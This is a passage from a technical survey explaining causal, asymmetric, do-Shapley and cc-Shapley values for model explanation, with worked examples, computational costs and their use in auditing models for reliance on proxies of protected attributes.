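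Both analyses found almost no difference between asymmetric causal and asymmetric conditional values, probably because of the special case above. The two season variables are a sine and a cosine of the date, which are uncorrelated over whole years, so their label makes little difference in a Gaussian model. Every other feature is either alone in its group or in a group whose features influence each other.

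The two season variables are functions of the date and together always lie on a circle, so when one is at its maximum, the other must be 0. A Gaussian distribution cannot represent this constraint, so when only one of the two is known, the method can draw a value for the other that matches no day of the year. Treating the pair as a single player would avoid the problem, and shapr allows this if the user also gives the causal order for groups instead of single features.

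### Do people find these explanations more natural?

Heskes and colleagues argue that causal Shapley values suit the way people think. They cite norm theory, which holds that people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. What counts as a normal temperature depends on the season, so a good explanation should treat 13 degrees differently in October and December. They did not test the explanations on users, but they call for user studies.

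Later user studies have tested other kinds of causal explanation. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), participants preferred explanations generated by causal reasoning to those generated by heuristics, for every type of explanation in the study. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) compares SHAP with an interactive causal diagram for non-expert users. Neither shows whether causal Shapley values help people understand a prediction better. Even a clear preference for them would be weak evidence of better understanding, since conditional values made participants in a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues more confident but not more accurate.

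*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) uses causal Shapley values to explain the decisions of a deep reinforcement learning agent controlling a robot, and shows the direct and indirect effects of each feature. The researchers describe these explanations as most useful to data scientists and developers, and suggest turning them into counterfactual statements for everyone else. They also want a way to declare that one part of a system has no effect on another. A chain graph can express this by leaving out the arrows between the two parts, but a partial order alone cannot, because it lets each group depend on all the groups before it.

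### Software beyond Gaussian data

The original software, CauSHAPley, extended an early version of shapr and could use only the Gaussian method. The current shapr package can use any of its Monte Carlo estimators. The wider choice matters for data such as the credit example, where sex and occupation are categorical.

Regression estimators cannot compute causal Shapley values, because they learn the average prediction among cases with the known feature values, which is the conditional v(S). They never sample the unknown features, so they have no step where the causal order could be applied.

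Heskes and colleagues say that causal values need no more computation than conditional ones. This is roughly true of the Gaussian method, but less true of slower estimators. After the first group, each row has its own values for the earlier features, so the package must call the estimator once per row. With 1,000 draws, each later step of a coalition takes 1,000 calls per explained case. Asymmetric causal values reduce the work by restricting the order of the features, and in the bike-rental analysis they need only 20 of the 128 coalitions.

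The usual error check for v(S) cannot validate causal values, because it compares the estimate with the model's full prediction, and the conditional expectation always gets the best possible score. In the obesity example with a hidden common cause, the correct causal v(x1 only) is 0 for every patient, which would score worse than the conditional answer, 8·x1. An analyst can use the check to choose an estimator while calculating conditional values and then switch to causal ones, but the check doesn't test whether the causal order is right.

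### Applications and rival graphs

Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* lists several applications in health. Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied how socioeconomic conditions relate to the spread of COVID-19, using three plausible partial graphs instead of one. Su and colleagues (2025) used causal values in a study predicting deaths among haemodialysis patients, to address possible bias from confounding features. The method can help with confounding between features, as in the obesity example, but because it explains the model's prediction, it cannot show whether a feature affects the actual risk of death.

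*Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* calculates causal values for every graph that a discovery algorithm considers equally compatible with the data, and reports the whole list. If the data contained only season and temperature, such an algorithm could not tell which causes which, and the list would contain both (4, 6) and (0, 10). This is more informative than picking one graph arbitrarily, though the list covers only the kinds of graph that the algorithm considers. (*Causal SHAP*, despite its name, is the different method described earlier.)

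*CAGE* (2024) extends the idea from single predictions to a feature's importance for the model as a whole. It gives little importance to features that help predict the outcome but are effects of other features. The paper warns that adding causal knowledge to an explanation does not mean that the model relies on that knowledge. In the running example, the season's 4 units come from the analyst's graph and the data, while the model uses only the temperature.

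### Objections from outside the method

*cc-Shapley* argues that causal values can give misleading credit to a suppressor, a feature that helps a model only by removing noise from another feature. In its example, a model predicts diabetes from blood glucose and the carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast. Both diabetes and breakfast raise glucose, so a good model corrects for breakfast. On the log-odds scale, the ideal model is 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates, plus a constant. One extra gram of carbohydrates raises glucose by 0.4 units.

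Suppose a patient ate 25 grams more carbohydrate than average. Setting the model's carbohydrate input to this value lowers the log odds by 4, whichever feature enters first. If carbohydrates enter first, they also raise the expected glucose, which adds 4 back. The direct effect is therefore −4 and the average indirect effect is +2, which gives a causal Shapley value of −2.

The negative value correctly describes the model, which lowers its prediction when carbohydrates rise and glucose stays the same. The paper calls the value false because a large breakfast does not protect anyone from diabetes, but it would be a mistake to read the value as describing the effect of carbohydrates on the disease.

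Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) raise several further objections in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. One concerns a chain in which a signal X affects a mediator M, which affects the outcome Y, and the best model of Y uses M alone. If X and M both have the value 1 and average 0.5, causal Shapley values give each of them 0.25. Urbaniak and colleagues object that this fails to separate the direct cause from the indirect one. That is true of the totals, but the method of Heskes and colleagues also splits each value into direct and indirect parts. This split separates the two causes completely, since the credit for X is all indirect and the credit for M is all direct.

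Another example is a bank that usually rejects women without looking at their credit records. Alice has bad credit and is refused a loan. Causal values attribute 0.174 of the increase in her probability of rejection to her credit and only 0.107 to her gender, even though the bank probably never looked at her credit. Gender and credit do not affect each other here, so conditional values are the same.

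These numbers mean that, averaged over the two orders, bad credit lowers the chance of a loan more than being a woman does. That is a reasonable comparison of averages, but it does not explain why the bank rejected Alice in particular. Explaining her rejection requires asking what would have happened to her if one fact had been different while others, such as the missing credit check, stayed the same. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) also start from the question of why a particular outcome occurred, and propose counterfactual Shapley values to answer it.

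The most serious objection for someone using the method is that it can require the model's predictions for impossible inputs. Urbaniak and colleagues add a third feature to the bank's model, which records whether the applicant failed a credit check. Only people with bad credit can fail one. To evaluate the coalition containing only this feature for a man who failed, the method sets the feature to "failed check" and draws his credit from the whole population, because a check does not affect the credit record that came before it. Half of the draws combine good credit with a failed check. No such case exists, so the data do not determine what the model should predict for it.

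A trained model would still return a number for these rows, but only by extrapolating, as it does for the impossible rows that the marginal rule creates. This problem can arise whenever a coalition contains an effect but not its cause. Conditional values avoid it by inferring the cause from the effect, but causal values exclude that inference. Requiring causes to enter first removes these coalitions, but it makes the values depend more on the assumed order, as the XOR example showed.

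## Attributing the real-world outcome instead of the prediction

Causal Shapley values intervene on real-world features but measure the effect on the model's prediction, f(X). Replacing f(X) with the real outcome Y changes which features can receive credit. Every feature that a model uses causes its prediction but may not cause the outcome. For example, a model can use a fever to predict an infection that the fever didn't cause.

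Suppose a bike-rental company records the temperature and its takings each day, both relative to an average day. One extra unit of temperature raises the expected number of rentals by 10. Concerts and other events also affect rentals but are unrelated to the temperature, and each rental brings in $2. The best model of rentals is f = takings/2, which doesn't use the temperature. On a day with a temperature of 1 and takings of $30, it correctly predicts 15 more rentals than average.

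| Values | Explains | Temperature | Takings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | f | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Conditional | f | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Causal | f | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| do-Shapley | Y | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first three rows are reasonable explanations of the prediction, because the takings are the model's only input, but poor explanations of the rentals. Adding $30 to the till doesn't cause any bike rentals, so do-Shapley values give the takings zero.

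### Defining do-Shapley values

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define the value of a coalition as the expected outcome after an intervention:

v(S) = E[Y given do(X_S = x_S)]

The do-Shapley value of feature i is then

φ_i = the sum, over all S without i, of weight(S) × { E[Y given do(x_S, x_i)] − E[Y given do(x_S)] }

with the usual Shapley weights. (The version of this formula in *cc-Shapley* subtracts E[Y given do(x_i)] instead, which appears to be a misprint.)

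In the example, setting the temperature to 1 raises the expected rentals by 10, whether or not someone has also set the takings. Setting the takings never changes the rentals. Parafita and colleagues prove more generally that a feature gets zero if no chain of arrows leads from it to the outcome. Intervening on such a feature cuts the arrows into it, and no arrows out of it reach Y, so adding it to any S never changes v(S). This covers effects of the outcome and features that merely share a cause with it. One can delete all of them from the graph before the calculation.

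Jung and colleagues illustrate the method with a video streaming company that wants to know why customers stay. It has data on sales calls, discounts, monthly usage, reported bugs and five other features. The company could enter any combination of these into a model of customer retention, but it cannot go back and observe what customers would have done with fewer bugs, so it has to work out E[Y given do(x_S)] from past data and a causal graph.

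They also prove that do-Shapley values are the only ones that meet four requirements. Three are versions of efficiency, nullity and symmetry for the effects of interventions on Y. The fourth is that the sum of the values in any coalition must approximate, in a weighted least-squares sense, the effect of setting that coalition's features. Since the requirements refer to effects of interventions on Y, the theorem supports this way of dividing a causal effect but gives no reason to divide a causal effect rather than a prediction.

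The analyst still chooses which features are players. Suppose the season affects rentals only through the temperature, and both features are players. On a day when both equal 1, the season gets 4 and the temperature gets 6, as in the earlier bike-rental example. Jung and colleagues suggest including only the direct causes if the analyst wants indirect causes to get nothing. The temperature would then get all 10.

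### What do-Shapley values leave unexplained

The do-Shapley values in the table add up to 10, although there were 15 extra rentals. These values explain the expected outcome, which is an average over all days with that temperature, so they leave out the effect of this day's concert. Parafita and colleagues show how to account for the difference if the outcome is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and no hidden cause affects both the outcome and a feature. They add the noise to the game as an extra player. Its value is the actual outcome minus the expected outcome given the direct causes, here 15 − 10 = 5, and the other values do not change. Without these assumptions, explaining a particular outcome requires counterfactual reasoning about that case, which they leave to future work.

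The zeros also depend entirely on the graph. In one demonstration, Parafita and colleagues used common sense to draw a graph of ten features from a 2015 US health survey, with diabetes as the outcome. The graph has no path from smoking to diabetes, so smoking gets a do-Shapley value of zero for every respondent, regardless of the data. Many doctors regard smoking as a risk factor for type 2 diabetes, and adding one arrow to the graph could give it a nonzero value. Parafita and colleagues warn that the example's medical conclusions are not rigorous.

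### One formula per coalition or one fitted model

The original approach derives a separate formula for each coalition, which expresses v(S) in terms of quantities one can estimate from the data. In the earlier salary example, the effect of setting education is an average over age, and the effect of setting seniority is an average over age and education. Setting both requires another regression, averaged over age.

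Parafita and colleagues avoid these separate formulas by fitting one structural model to all the data. Each variable's equation takes its direct causes and a random noise term as inputs. To estimate v(S), the program

1. draws the noise terms at random,
2. works through the equations in causal order, but holds the features in S at their actual values,
3. records the resulting Y, and averages it over many draws.

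The same fitted model serves every coalition and every case.

Even when the effects are identifiable, the estimated do-Shapley values are exact only if the model fits the data perfectly, so Parafita and colleagues tested how much an imperfect fit matters. They simulated data from known equations, trained several kinds of structural model and compared the results with do-Shapley values from the true equations, repeating the experiment 30 times. Models that fitted the data better gave more accurate values. A linear model's values were inaccurate, while those from flexible neural networks were the closest to the true ones, even when one common cause was hidden.

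Marginal values differed clearly from the true do-Shapley values in this test. Features A and B affected the outcome only through a third feature, C. The marginal calculation gave too much credit to C and too little to A and B.

Every structural model in the test had the correct graph, so the test didn't measure the effect of errors in the arrows. One of the three formula-based estimators that Jung and colleagues developed combines a model of the outcome with a model of how features take their values, which makes it more robust to mistakes in either. Parafita and colleagues know of no such guarantee for a single structural model.

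### Grouping coalitions that must have the same value

Many coalitions have the same v(S) because one intervention makes another irrelevant. If the season affects rentals only through the temperature, then setting both has the same effect as setting the temperature alone. To save time, Parafita and colleagues' algorithm removes every member whose paths to the outcome all pass through other members before it evaluates a coalition. It then checks whether it has already evaluated the reduced coalition.

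The number of coalitions the algorithm can skip depends on the causal graph. In random graphs with up to 20 features, the share of coalitions left to evaluate approached the probability of an arrow between two variables. With an arrow between one pair in ten, the algorithm skipped about 90 percent of the coalitions. It can't skip any if every feature is a direct cause of the outcome.

Parafita and colleagues also timed the calculation on a laptop, using simple linear equations. On graphs with a quarter of the possible arrows, the algorithm was about ten times as fast as evaluating every sampled coalition separately, and twice as fast as storing results only for exact repeats. The gain was much smaller with 100 features and 1,000 random orders, probably because reduced coalitions seldom repeat when there are so many features. In that case, training took 16 seconds and the explanation took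 21 minutes instead of 26. More flexible equations would make each evaluation slower.

Witter and colleagues take the idea further by grouping all equivalent coalitions into classes in advance. Each class has a smallest member and a largest one, and contains every coalition between them. For the season and temperature, there are three classes:

| Class | v | Weight for season | Weight for temperature |
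|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing set | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| Season only | 8 | ½ | −½ |
| Temperature, with or without season | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each v by its weight and summing gives 4 for the season and 6 for the temperature. The weights depend only on the sizes of the smallest and largest coalitions in the class and on whether the feature is in the smallest, only in the largest, or in neither.

To find the classes, the algorithm starts with the coalition of all features. It removes, one at a time, each member that still has a clear path to the outcome, then repeats this from each new class it reaches. It evaluates v once per class, so the running time grows with the number of classes instead of the number of coalitions. In a chain of 20 features, where each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, the 1,048,576 coalitions fall into 21 classes. If all 20 are direct causes,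 every coalition is its own class, so grouping doesn't reduce the number of evaluations.

When there are too many classes to evaluate, Witter and colleagues sample some of them and pass the results to an existing estimator. The sampling moves from each class to its neighbours so that no evaluation repeats an earlier one. They tested this with two general-purpose estimators, RegressionMSR and LeverageSHAP, on structural models learned from 156 datasets. The table gives the median relative squared error.

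| Evaluations as a share of the classes | RegressionMSR | RegressionMSR with classes | LeverageSHAP | LeverageSHAP with classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0079 | 0.00038 | 0.0082 | 0.0098 |
| 50% | 0.00088 | 0.000011 | 0.0019 | 0.0048 |
| 75% | 0.00014 | 0.0000006 | 0.00048 | 0.00099 |
| 100% | 0.0000044 | under 10⁻¹² | 0.00024 | under 10⁻¹² |

Using the classes cut the median error of RegressionMSR by a factor of 20 or more. But the median error of LeverageSHAP was higher with the classes than without them until the budget covered every class, at which point the calculation is exact and neither estimator is needed. Witter and colleagues' claim that their versions consistently beat the originals is therefore true only of RegressionMSR. The versions with classes also take longer for the same number of evaluations because the program has to search the graph, though this matters little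 if each evaluation is slow.

### When the features are effects of the outcome

Do-Shapley values are not useful for diagnosis, where the features are mostly symptoms and test results. A disease causes its symptoms, so every symptom gets zero credit, however informative it is. Conditional Shapley values do credit symptoms, but they can also credit features unrelated to the disease. Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe designed cc-Shapley values to avoid both problems.

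Their main example is the suppressor described earlier. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the equation

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrates average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

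What patients eat for breakfast is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, but the two become related once the doctor knows the glucose reading. If the reading is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it explains the reading. Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable on a path with arrows pointing into it from both sides. Two independent causes of a collider generally become dependent among cases with the same value of the collider, which is called collider bias. Martin and Haufe define a suppressor as any feature connected to the outcome through a path that contains a collider.

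Their remedy is to observe the feature being scored but intervene on the others:

φ_i = the sum, over all S without i, of weight(S) × { E[Y given x_i, do(x_S)] − E[Y given do(x_S)] }

Setting a patient's glucose from outside, say with an infusion, would cut its links to breakfast and diabetes. Neither would then explain the reading, so knowing the size of the breakfast would not help predict diabetes. An intervention cannot open a path that a collider blocks. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the outcome therefore gets a cc-Shapley value of zero.

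### A patient with a large breakfast

A patient eats 120 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast and then has a glucose reading of 133. A healthy person's expected reading after that breakfast is 85 + 0.4 × 120 = 133, so the reading is exactly normal. If we don't know about the breakfast, the reading looks more like diabetes, because it is closer to the average for patients with diabetes (149) than to the average for healthy patients (109).

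| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Carbohydrates only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 28.2% |
| Both | 0.006% |

The conditional Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders:

- carbohydrates: ½ × (0.15 − 0.15) + ½ × (0.00006 − 0.282) = −0.141
- glucose: ½ × (0.282 − 0.15) + ½ × (0.00006 − 0.15) = −0.009

Almost all of the reduction in risk goes to carbohydrates. For cc-Shapley values, only the second term for carbohydrates changes. When glucose is set from outside, the probability is 15 percent both before and after the doctor learns about the breakfast, so carbohydrates get 0. Glucose still gets −0.009, because nothing in the example affects carbohydrates and setting them is therefore equivalent to observing them.

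Information about breakfast still affects the cc-Shapley value of glucose. If the patient had eaten only 20 grams of carbohydrates, the same glucose reading of 133 would be exactly what one expects with diabetes, and the probability of diabetes would be 99.8 percent. The cc-Shapley value of glucose would rise to 0.49, while that of carbohydrates would stay at 0.

Whether 0 is a better answer than −0.141 depends on how people interpret the value. The conditional value correctly describes the evidence, since learning about the breakfast lowers the probability from 28 percent to almost zero. But readers may wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe argue that a negative value can come from either suppression or a real protective effect, and that readers cannot tell which from the values alone.

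A cc-Shapley value of zero also doesn't mean that a model ignores the feature or would be as accurate without it. In this example, carbohydrates get a value of zero, but the best possible diagnosis is wrong for about 5 percent of patients when the doctor knows only glucose, and for about 1.5 percent when the doctor knows both features.

### Why the values no longer add up

The patient's probability of diabetes is 0.15 below average, but the cc-Shapley values add up to only −0.009. They don't add up to the full difference because, unlike with ordinary Shapley values, the steps don't each start where the previous one ended.

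| Order | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates, then glucose | 15% → 15% | 15% → 0.006% |
| Glucose, then carbohydrates | 15% → 28.2% | 15% → 15% |

In the second order, glucose raises the probability to 28.2 percent, but the next step starts from 15 percent again because setting glucose, unlike observing it, gives no evidence about diabetes. The calculation therefore omits the fall from 28.2 percent to almost zero. Half of that fall is 0.141, which is the missing amount.

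The full coalition has no single value. The probability is 0.006 percent when glucose is observed and carbohydrates are set, but 15 percent when carbohydrates are observed and glucose is set. Shapley's theorem requires one number for each coalition, so it does not apply. Martin and Haufe accept this because their method has to treat the scored feature differently from the others. The scored feature has to keep its non-causal links with the outcome, or symptoms would get zero, and the other features have to lose theirs, or suppressors would get credit.

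The cc-Shapley values can also add up to more than the amount being divided. The temperature and the takings each get 10, although there are only 15 units to divide. Temperature adds 10 in both orders, because setting the takings from outside does not reveal how many bikes people rented. The takings add 15 on their own and 5 after the temperature, which average 10. A cc-Shapley value is therefore not a feature's share of the prediction.

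Asymmetric Shapley values that put causes first are another way to give carbohydrates zero. They allow only one order here, carbohydrates and then glucose, and they don't change the sum of the attributions.

| Values | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.141 | −0.009 | −0.150 |
| Asymmetric, carbohydrates first | 0 | −0.150 | −0.150 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.009 | −0.009 |

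The asymmetric values are arguably the best explanation for this patient, because they attribute the low risk to a glucose reading that is normal for someone who has just eaten so much. The cc-Shapley value of glucose is close to zero only because two large effects nearly cancel: +0.066 when the reading is added first and −0.075 when it is added after the breakfast feature.

Martin and Haufe object that asymmetric values give fever nothing in chains such as the earlier one from disease to inflammation to fever. The cc-Shapley value of fever is half of what fever contributes on its own, because the average still includes the order in which fever comes first.

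Scoring each feature alone, as E[Y given x_i] − E[Y], would be a simpler way to avoid suppressors, but it misses features that matter only in combination, such as the two inputs of the XOR function. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two independent features that are each 0 or 1, but their example doesn't quite work, because learning that one feature is 1 raises the expected product from ¼ to ½. For XOR, the cc-Shapley values are the same as the conditional ones, and both features get credit.

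### Simulated systems and protein data

In another invented example, body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two blood measurements. The conditional Shapley values make a high BMI look protective, because the blood measurements are colliders between BMI and diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of BMI equals the change in risk from learning BMI alone, whatever the blood measurements are, which is about +0.14 for a BMI of 35.

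Martin and Haufe then looked at how often colliders distort results. They generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and an outcome Y, and measured how Y varied with one feature, X1, in three situations, with X1 alone, with a second feature X2 also observed, and with X2 set by intervention. In a simple example of a collider, X1 and Y are independent with equal variances, and X2 is their sum plus noise of the same variance. The coefficient of X1 is 0 when X1 is considered alone, −½ when X2 is also observed, and 0 when X2 is set by intervention.

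The simulations showed the same pattern. Where X2 acted mostly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient of X1 far from its original value, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. The second result follows from the theory, so the experiment mainly shows that collider bias is easy to produce in random systems. Martin and Haufe used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to find the graphs rather than giving them to their program. The simulated systems met all the algorithm's conditions, so it would probably do worse on most real data.

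For a real example, they used Sachs and colleagues' 2005 dataset of protein concentrations in single cells. They kept eight proteins whose causal relations are fairly well established, each with three concentration levels, and treated the protein PKA as the outcome. They fitted a classifier to predict each protein from its direct causes, then used the resulting structural model to simulate data for both kinds of values.

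For the protein Jnk, the conditional and cc-Shapley values agreed. For PKC, they differed. Higher levels of PKC on its own go with slightly higher levels of PKA, and PKC's cc-Shapley values kept this slight positive relation, while its conditional values were mixed or even negative. Many high readings of P38 also got negative conditional values, and the cc-Shapley values were again closer to the relation P38 has with PKA on its own.

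This shows that the choice of method can change the sign of a result on realistic data. It is weaker evidence that the cc-Shapley values are correct, because nobody compared them with an independent measure of each protein's importance. Agreement with the one-feature analysis is also partly built into the method, since the cc-Shapley value equals the one-feature value when the other features affect neither the outcome nor the scored feature.

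### What the methods cost

Both methods require a full causal graph. Do-Shapley values can allow for some hidden common causes, but Martin and Haufe assume there are none when they define cc-Shapley values, and they call this assumption an oversimplification in most applications.

Cc-Shapley values also take more computation than do-Shapley values. One fitted structural model can directly simulate every coalition for do-Shapley values, but cc-Shapley values also require training prediction models, because the scored feature is observed instead of set. For every feature and every S, Martin and Haufe simulate data after intervening on the features in S, then train one model to predict Y from S and another to predict Y from S and the scored feature. With 20 features, there are more than 10 million combinations of scored feature and S. Even in the two-feature breakfast example, they trained each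 model on 3 million simulated patients. They suggest that the faster methods for do-Shapley values might help but did not test this, so for now cc-Shapley values are practical only for a handful of features.

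## Auditing a model that may rely on correlated proxies

Removing sex or ethnicity from a model's inputs does not necessarily remove the information. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that models often reconstruct an excluded attribute from neutral features, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples of these proxies. An auditor who asks whether a model "uses" sex may therefore be asking any of four questions, which call for different Shapley values.

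| Question | Suitable values | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the attribute as an input? | Marginal | Whether other inputs stand in for it |
| Does the output carry information about the attribute? | Conditional | Whether the link is causal or harmless |
| Does the attribute change the output by changing other features? | Causal, with the indirect part listed separately | Whether the assumed causal order is right |
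| Are the paths from the attribute to the output permitted? | Asymmetric, with permitted features first | Which features ought to be permitted |

A harmless example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a shop's model recommends a bicycle frame one third as long as the customer's height. Half the customers are men, who average 177 cm, and half are women, who average 165 cm. For a man of 183 cm, the model recommends 61 cm, which is 4 cm above the average recommendation of 57 cm. If the auditor includes sex among the features to explain, its values are:

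- **Marginal: 0.** The model does not use sex.
- **Conditional: 1.** Learning that the customer is a man raises the expected frame size from 57 to 59 cm, but adds nothing once his height is known. The average of 2 and 0 is 1.
- **Causal: 1, all indirect.** This assumes that sex affects height and that nothing confounds the two.
- **Asymmetric, with height first: 0.** Sex adds nothing after height.

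Few people would object to this model, so the conditional value of 1 is not evidence of discrimination. If the same formula set salaries instead of frame sizes, many people would object, but the four values would not change. The values describe how the attribute and the output are related, and someone still has to judge whether that relation is acceptable.

A model can rely on a proxy for a protected attribute even when that attribute has a causal value of zero. Suppose an employer's model scores applicants on their accents, and the region where people grew up affects both their accent and their religion. Changing someone's religion would not change their accent, so religion gets a causal value of zero. The employer could still be using accent to screen out members of one religion. The conditional value of religion would reflect its correlation with accent.

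### Two identical proxies

Suppose a lender's data contain two neighbourhood scores, P1 based on postcode and P2 based on school district, both proxies for ethnicity. Each score has mean 0, and P1 = P2 for every applicant. One model is 10·P1 and another is 5·P1 + 5·P2. For an applicant with P1 = P2 = 1, both models predict 10. The average prediction is 0, so the applicant's Shapley values must sum to 10 under either model.

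| Values of (P1, P2) | Model 10·P1 | Model 5·P1 + 5·P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Conditional | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Asymmetric, P1 first | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Causal, hidden common cause | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
| Causal, P1 causes P2 | (10, 0) | (7.5, 2.5) |

The causal values follow from the formulas that Heskes and colleagues give for linear models.

Suppose the auditor's rules allow postcode but forbid school district. The first model passes and the second fails under marginal values, although the two treat every applicant identically. Both models fail under conditional values, and both pass under asymmetric values with P1 first.

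No amount of data of this kind can settle how to divide the credit. Even the model's formula may be an arbitrary result of training. For example, ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, would give 5 and 5, while a lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which is the same for 5 and 5 as for 10 and 0. The marginal values correctly show which formula the lender ended up with, but only the total of 10 is the same in every row.

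A similar problem arises when proxies are closely correlated but not identical, and real proxies are rarely identical. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found that retraining a model with a different random seed made the ranking of features unstable in 68 percent of them. They also prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can always reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature.

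One paper concludes that proxy audits based on SHAP are unreliable under collinearity and compares their results to a coin flip. This is accurate for two interchangeable features but too strong as a general claim. In the paper's credit example, the stated reasons for rejecting applicants changed between models in 20 percent of cases at a correlation of 0.3, in none at 0.5 to 0.7, and in 28 percent at 0.9. Whether a ranking flips also depends on how much the two features differ in importance.

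Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances from at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The result describes what the training procedure tends to produce. An auditor of one deployed model still needs that model's own values, because that model makes the decisions that affect people. The auditor also has to repeat the audit after each retraining.

### A network trained to hide its use of sex

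Frye and colleagues show that a model can stop using an attribute without changing much else. They trained a neural network to predict income from the census data, then trained it for another 200 epochs with an added penalty. The penalty grew with the change in the model's output when they switched a person's recorded sex and kept the other inputs the same.

The altered network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for more than 98.5 percent of people. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, while its conditional Shapley value changed little.

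Both results follow almost directly from the set-up. The penalty targets the changes in output that give sex a marginal value, and the two networks give nearly the same outputs on real data, so their conditional values should be similar. The experiment adds evidence that such a model is easy to make. An organisation could use the same trick to pass an audit based only on marginal values.

The experiment does not show how the altered network keeps its predictions. The network may infer sex from other features, such as whether a person is recorded as a husband, or the sex input may have affected few predictions before the change. The conditional value cannot distinguish these explanations. The value would also be the same for a company that had left sex out from the start and arrived at the same predictions.

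The conditional values of an accurate model reflect what predicts the outcome, so sex will receive credit wherever men and women differ in income. This includes any part of the difference that comes from hours worked, which an auditor might consider a legitimate basis for the prediction. A large conditional value is a good reason to investigate, but the auditor must then find out which features carry the information.

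### Fair and unfair admissions

A resolving variable is a feature that a sensitive attribute may influence and that may legitimately influence the decision. Frye and colleagues use the example of college admissions, where men and women may apply to different departments, some of which are harder to get into. They treat the effect of gender through the choice of department as fair, and any other effect of gender on admission as unresolved discrimination.

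To measure it, they require department to enter before gender and let the test score enter at any point. The asymmetric value of gender is then what gender adds once the department is known. This reverses the causes-first order they used for the census data.

The method was tested on two simulated datasets. In both, 80 percent of women apply to one department and 80 percent of men to the other, and test scores have the same distribution for both sexes. In the fair data, admission depends only on the score and the department. In the unfair data, it also depends on an unrecorded referral, which two-thirds of men but only one-third of women receive.

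The fair and unfair processes have similar overall admission rates. Frye and colleagues report that 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women get in under the fair process, compared with 64 and 36 percent under the unfair one. But according to their formulas, a man applying to either department in the unfair data has a chance of admission about 11 percentage points higher than a woman applying to the same department.

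The asymmetric Shapley value of gender was close to zero for a neural network trained on the fair data, but not for one trained on the unfair data, which could use gender as a proxy for the missing referrals. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases, because they generally give gender some credit in both.

The formulas in the paper's appendix do not match the reported admission rates. Under these formulas, most women apply to the department that admits about 70 percent of applicants and most men apply to the one that admits about 30 percent, although the text describes the women's department as more competitive. With the formulas as printed, the fair process would therefore admit 62 percent of women and 38 percent of men.

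This looks like a misprint. Swapping the two departments' admission rates reproduces the reported figures for the fair data and gives 66 and 34 percent for the unfair data, close to the reported 64 and 36. The conclusion about fairness holds whichever department is harder to enter, because gender adds nothing in the fair data once the department is known.

A more serious limitation is that Frye and colleagues averaged the Shapley values in a way that measures gender's contribution to accuracy, and a biased model can score zero on this measure. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a department that admits half of each group, but a model gives every man a 60 percent chance of admission and every woman 40 percent. Using gender moves the predictions closer to the actual outcome for admitted men and rejected women, but further away by the same amount for rejected men and admitted women,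 so gender's contribution to accuracy is zero.

The individual values reveal the bias because gender adds 10 percentage points for each man and subtracts 10 for each woman. This problem did not arise in the simulation because the admission decisions that the network learned to predict were already biased. An auditor should report the individual values for each group as well as any average based on accuracy.

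### Who decides which variables are resolving?

In the fair admissions data, treating department as a resolving variable gives gender a value of zero. If gender enters first instead, the same model and data give it a value of 12 percentage points, because learning that an applicant is a man raises his expected chance of admission from 50 to 62 percent.

Frye and colleagues advise users to add causal knowledge only after an expert has verified it. An expert on admissions could confirm that gender affects which department applicants choose, but whether the college may let that choice affect admission is a legal and ethical question. For example, if the college gave fewer places to a department because it attracted women, many people would not accept department as a resolving variable.

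The audited organisation has an incentive to classify as many features as possible as resolving, so it should not decide alone which ones qualify. In some industries, regulators make part of this decision. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), New York's financial regulator requires insurers to demonstrate that the characteristics they use do not act as proxies for protected classes in ways that may lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination. But someone still has to apply such a rule to each variable. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* reports that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and that it is unclear how to set thresholds that work across demographic groups.

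A feature can be partly legitimate and partly a proxy for a protected attribute. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* describes a test for this. The analyst fits a regression without the protected attribute, then adds it and checks whether the other coefficients change. Suppose one unit of annual mileage raises expected insurance claims by 4, one unit of a protected attribute A raises them by 6, and A is on average 0.5 higher for each extra unit of mileage. Without A, the coefficient of mileage is 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7. Adding A lowers it to 4, so 3 of the 7 units came from mileage standing in for A.

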